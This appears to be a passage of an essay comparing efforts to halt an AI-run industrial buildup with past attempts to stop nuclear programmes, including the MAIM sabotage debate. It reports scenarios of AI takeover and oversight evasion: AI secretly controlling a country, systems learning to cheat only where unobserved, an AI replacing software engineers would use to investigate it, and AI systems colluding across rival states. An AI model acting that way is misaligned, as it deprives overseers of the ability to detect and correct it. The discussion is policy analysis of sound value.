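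The case for waiting is also stronger for an AI buildup, because the buildup benefits its host every year it continues. In the earlier example of a government choosing whether to attack a nuclear programme now or next year, attacking now became the better choice once the programme's yearly chance of success passed 6.7 per cent. If a year of the AI buildup's benefits is worth 1, on the scale that counts intervention as a loss of 4 and the feared outcome as a loss of 10, waiting remains the better choice until the yearly risk of that outcome reaches about 23 per cent.

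But losing control to AI could be far worse than the arrival of one more nuclear-armed state. If the loss is 100 instead of 10, the limit falls to about 1.5 per cent. Two officials could agree that the same factories pose a risk of 5 per cent a year and still disagree about whether to act, because they value the possible loss differently.

### What could make an AI buildup easier to stop

Foreign governments trying to stop Kahuta and Natanz had to act from outside Pakistan and Iran. If an AI-run industry grows up in the United States or China, that country's own government will already have police, courts and regulators there. It can order a power company to cut the supply, without needing an air force or a foreign ally's consent. Of the differences from the nuclear cases, this one most favours intervention. The advantage disappears if the government does not want to act, or if an AI secretly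 controls the country, as in one of the scenarios from the LessWrong forum.

AI also depends on human suppliers. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) points out that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Lee thinks the workers may be as hard to replace as the machines. He argues that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge was never written down. People with that knowledge could halt a buildup by refusing to work.

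Neither kind of dependence is likely to last. Cotra replies to Lee that companies will train AI systems on the workers' knowledge because automating their jobs is profitable. Horowitz and Kahn note that smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced chips to China, and they expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually. Export controls on centrifuge parts became much less effective once Pakistan learned to copy what it could no longer buy, and the same could happen to controls on chips.

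Another difference is that an AI outside human control would threaten every country, including the one that built it. Middle Eastern governments could ignore a North Korean bomb because North Korea was unlikely to use it against them. No government could ignore a hostile AI for that reason, so a coalition against it could be unusually broad. But governments would first have to believe in the danger, and each might still hope that another would take on the burden of acting.

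### What could make it harder

Institutions that took years to respond to nuclear programmes would be too slow for an industry that doubles every year. The UN Security Council passed its first resolution on Iran's nuclear programme about four years after an exile group exposed Natanz. In four years, such an industry would grow to 16 times its original size.

Governments also have no agreed red line for AI. The United States had at least set Pakistan a 5 per cent limit on enrichment, though it hardly enforced the limit. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute, American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 by catching radioactive dust on paper filters, and even then some senior American officials did not want to believe it. The essay argues that a comparable instrument is unlikely to show when a rival has built superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses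 people in every intellectual field. It might be equally hard to recognise when an AI-run industry could survive without people.

Stopping an AI buildup would do more harm once the economy depends on it. At Christiano's talk, an audience member said that a power grid failure would already kill a large fraction of humanity, and Christiano agreed that this was plausible. If AI runs the grid, the warehouses and the hospitals' supplies, switching it off could do similar harm. A government could close the first few robot factories with little harm but, as with nuclear plants, it would have little evidence against them at that stage.

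The hardest difference to deal with is that an AI adversary may influence how people judge the danger. Iraq deceived its inspectors, but it did not supply them. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems do most of the monitoring and advise people on what the findings mean.

Christiano also describes how training could make this worse. If people catch an AI system cheating on a task and penalise it, the system may learn not to cheat, or it may learn to cheat only where nobody will notice. He thinks it is unclear which will happen. In one of his examples, a system that has done something wrong on a server replaces the software that engineers would use to investigate.

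A lack of alarms from AI monitors would then be weak evidence that all was well, just as the lack of visible weapons work was in Iraq after the Osirak raid. However, Christiano expects that if these failures are real, experiments will probably produce clear evidence of them in advance. Governments would still have to act on that evidence while AI was bringing them money and military power.

### Would states sabotage a rival's AI project?

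Much of the recent writing about stopping an AI project by force concerns rival states rather than an AI acting alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any major power would act to stop another from building superintelligence, because the builder could endanger the rest by using it to dominate them or by losing control of it. Rivals could secretly sabotage the AI's training, hack the builder's data centres or, at the extreme, bomb them.

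Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after Cold War mutual assured destruction. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep the stand-off stable, they propose that governments make clear how they would escalate, let rivals see more of what happens in their data centres, and build those centres far from cities.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective. They judge that AI sabotage lacks four of them: an unmistakable red line, a clear view of the threat, certainty about who is responsible, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three, because a defender may not keep the ability to strike back, an attack may not work, and a country may lose control of its own AI.

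They also point out that a state can advance towards superintelligence in steps too small for any one of them to justify a war. Sabotage may itself be easy to deter. A 2018 American review of nuclear policy said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, which would give China a strong reason not to try one.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, focuses on the red line that Hendrycks had suggested, a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI thinks this line comes too late, because the step from permitted work to a decisive advantage could be very short. Crossing the line is also hard to detect from abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but MIRI replies that a government can't make a believable threat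 over a line it needs those inspections to monitor.

MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers can restore a version of the AI saved before the attack, and attacks on the hardware may miss much of it. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

A rough calculation supports this doubt. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and an attack destroys nine tenths of it but new chips keep arriving on schedule. The country would have as many chips as before the attack in about 11 months. To gain more time, the attacker would have to destroy the chip factories as well or keep bombing new data centres.

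MIRI would therefore draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. Foreign governments could monitor both more easily, but a line there would also delay some of the benefits of AI.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that critics have judged MAIM by the wrong standard. MAIM threatens to act before an attack, as the United States did against Iran's nuclear programme, rather than to retaliate afterwards, as nuclear deterrence does. It therefore works even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

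Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that red lines do not have to be precise. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. They cite projections that automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. Even a state that refused to stop would have to spend money protecting its data centres, leaving less for research.

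The comparison with Iran gives MAIM only limited support. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and Israel and the United States still waited almost 23 years after the exposure of Natanz before bombing it. An attack on American or Chinese data centres today would be an attack on a nuclear power. Secret sabotage like Stuxnet is more plausible, but even the highest estimate of the delay Stuxnet caused is two years.

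Delaney quantifies the disagreement in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. He assumes that the United States leads in AI and that China is the likely saboteur, then breaks the argument into claims that each depend on the previous ones.

| Claim | Delaney's credence | An argument for it | An argument against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% | A small lead could grow quickly once AI does the research | Even superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon |
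| China will then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack | About 60% | China could not rely on American promises of restraint | China would fear escalation |
| The United States will back down rather than risk a world war | About 60% | American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | Work could continue in underground or scattered data centres |

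Multiplying the credences gives Delaney's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, will slow AI development by six months or more. Such a delay would fall far short of stopping it. The estimate would rise to 39 per cent if each credence were ten points higher, and fall to 15 per cent if each were ten points lower. Delaney treats the claims as largely independent, but he notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate.

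Even if such a stand-off began, it might not last. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, warn that it stays stable only while states can monitor one another's projects and damage them. Laboratory security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the technology, yet weak enough to let in foreign spies. Barnett and Scher consider the risk of war high and would prefer governments to build a shared ability to halt dangerous AI work everywhere.

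Iran's attacks on commercial data centres in March 2026 show that data centres can become targets, but they are weak evidence that a government at peace would start a war to stop an AI project. Iran was already at war with the United States and Israel, and a country at war has much less to lose by attacking one more kind of target. Most attacks on nuclear sites have also come during wars.

Rivalry between states could help or hinder people facing an AI that acts against all of them. A foreign government might notice a danger that the host country had overlooked. But the host would have reason to suspect that its rival was exaggerating the danger to slow it down. If AI systems in both countries were working together, as Karnofsky and Christiano fear, neither government could fully trust its own monitors.

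### Is it the wrong comparison?

Horowitz and Kahn think the nuclear comparison misleads AI policymakers, for three reasons. AI is useful in almost every part of the economy, whereas nuclear technology's most important political use is the bomb. Nuclear technology needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments can keep from one another, while anyone can copy software and some chips get past even the tightest controls. Owning a single crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, but the value of AI rises gradually as it improves. They allow that superintelligence could be an exception, but for AI in general they recommend standards like those for aviation, medicines and telecommunications.

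These are good reasons to doubt that governments could copy the NPT for AI, but the history of nuclear programmes is still relevant to whether people stop a buildup they can see. Bombs need rare material and have one obvious military purpose, and other governments still failed to prevent them in about half of the best-known cases since 1960. If AI is harder to restrict and more useful in peacetime, foreign governments should expect to do worse against it. The comparison is less informative about a government closing plants on its own soil, because most of the nuclear cases involve states trying to stop other states.

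*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works often justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs and could do great good or catastrophic harm. They also list many of the differences that Horowitz and Kahn stress, and add that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on.

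Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies ideas such as deterrence, makes bold proposals easier to discuss, and helps identify policies likely to fail. One example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve the American lead and rejected it. One of the reviewed works concludes that rivals will see AI rules as equally unfair if the rules lock in one country's advantage. Another argues that inspectors could verify an AI treaty about as well as past nuclear ones if they tracked chips instead of examining software.

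Several of the works note that the world has not agreed on the dangers of AI the way it did on those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. The Modern War Institute essay adds that the atomic bomb showed its power in an instant, whereas even a very powerful AI might take years to change the economy. Governments that tried to stop Pakistan, North Korea and Iran knew what a nuclear weapon does to a city, but people deciding whether to close an AI-run industry may have to choose before any comparable disaster has shown them what they are trying to prevent.
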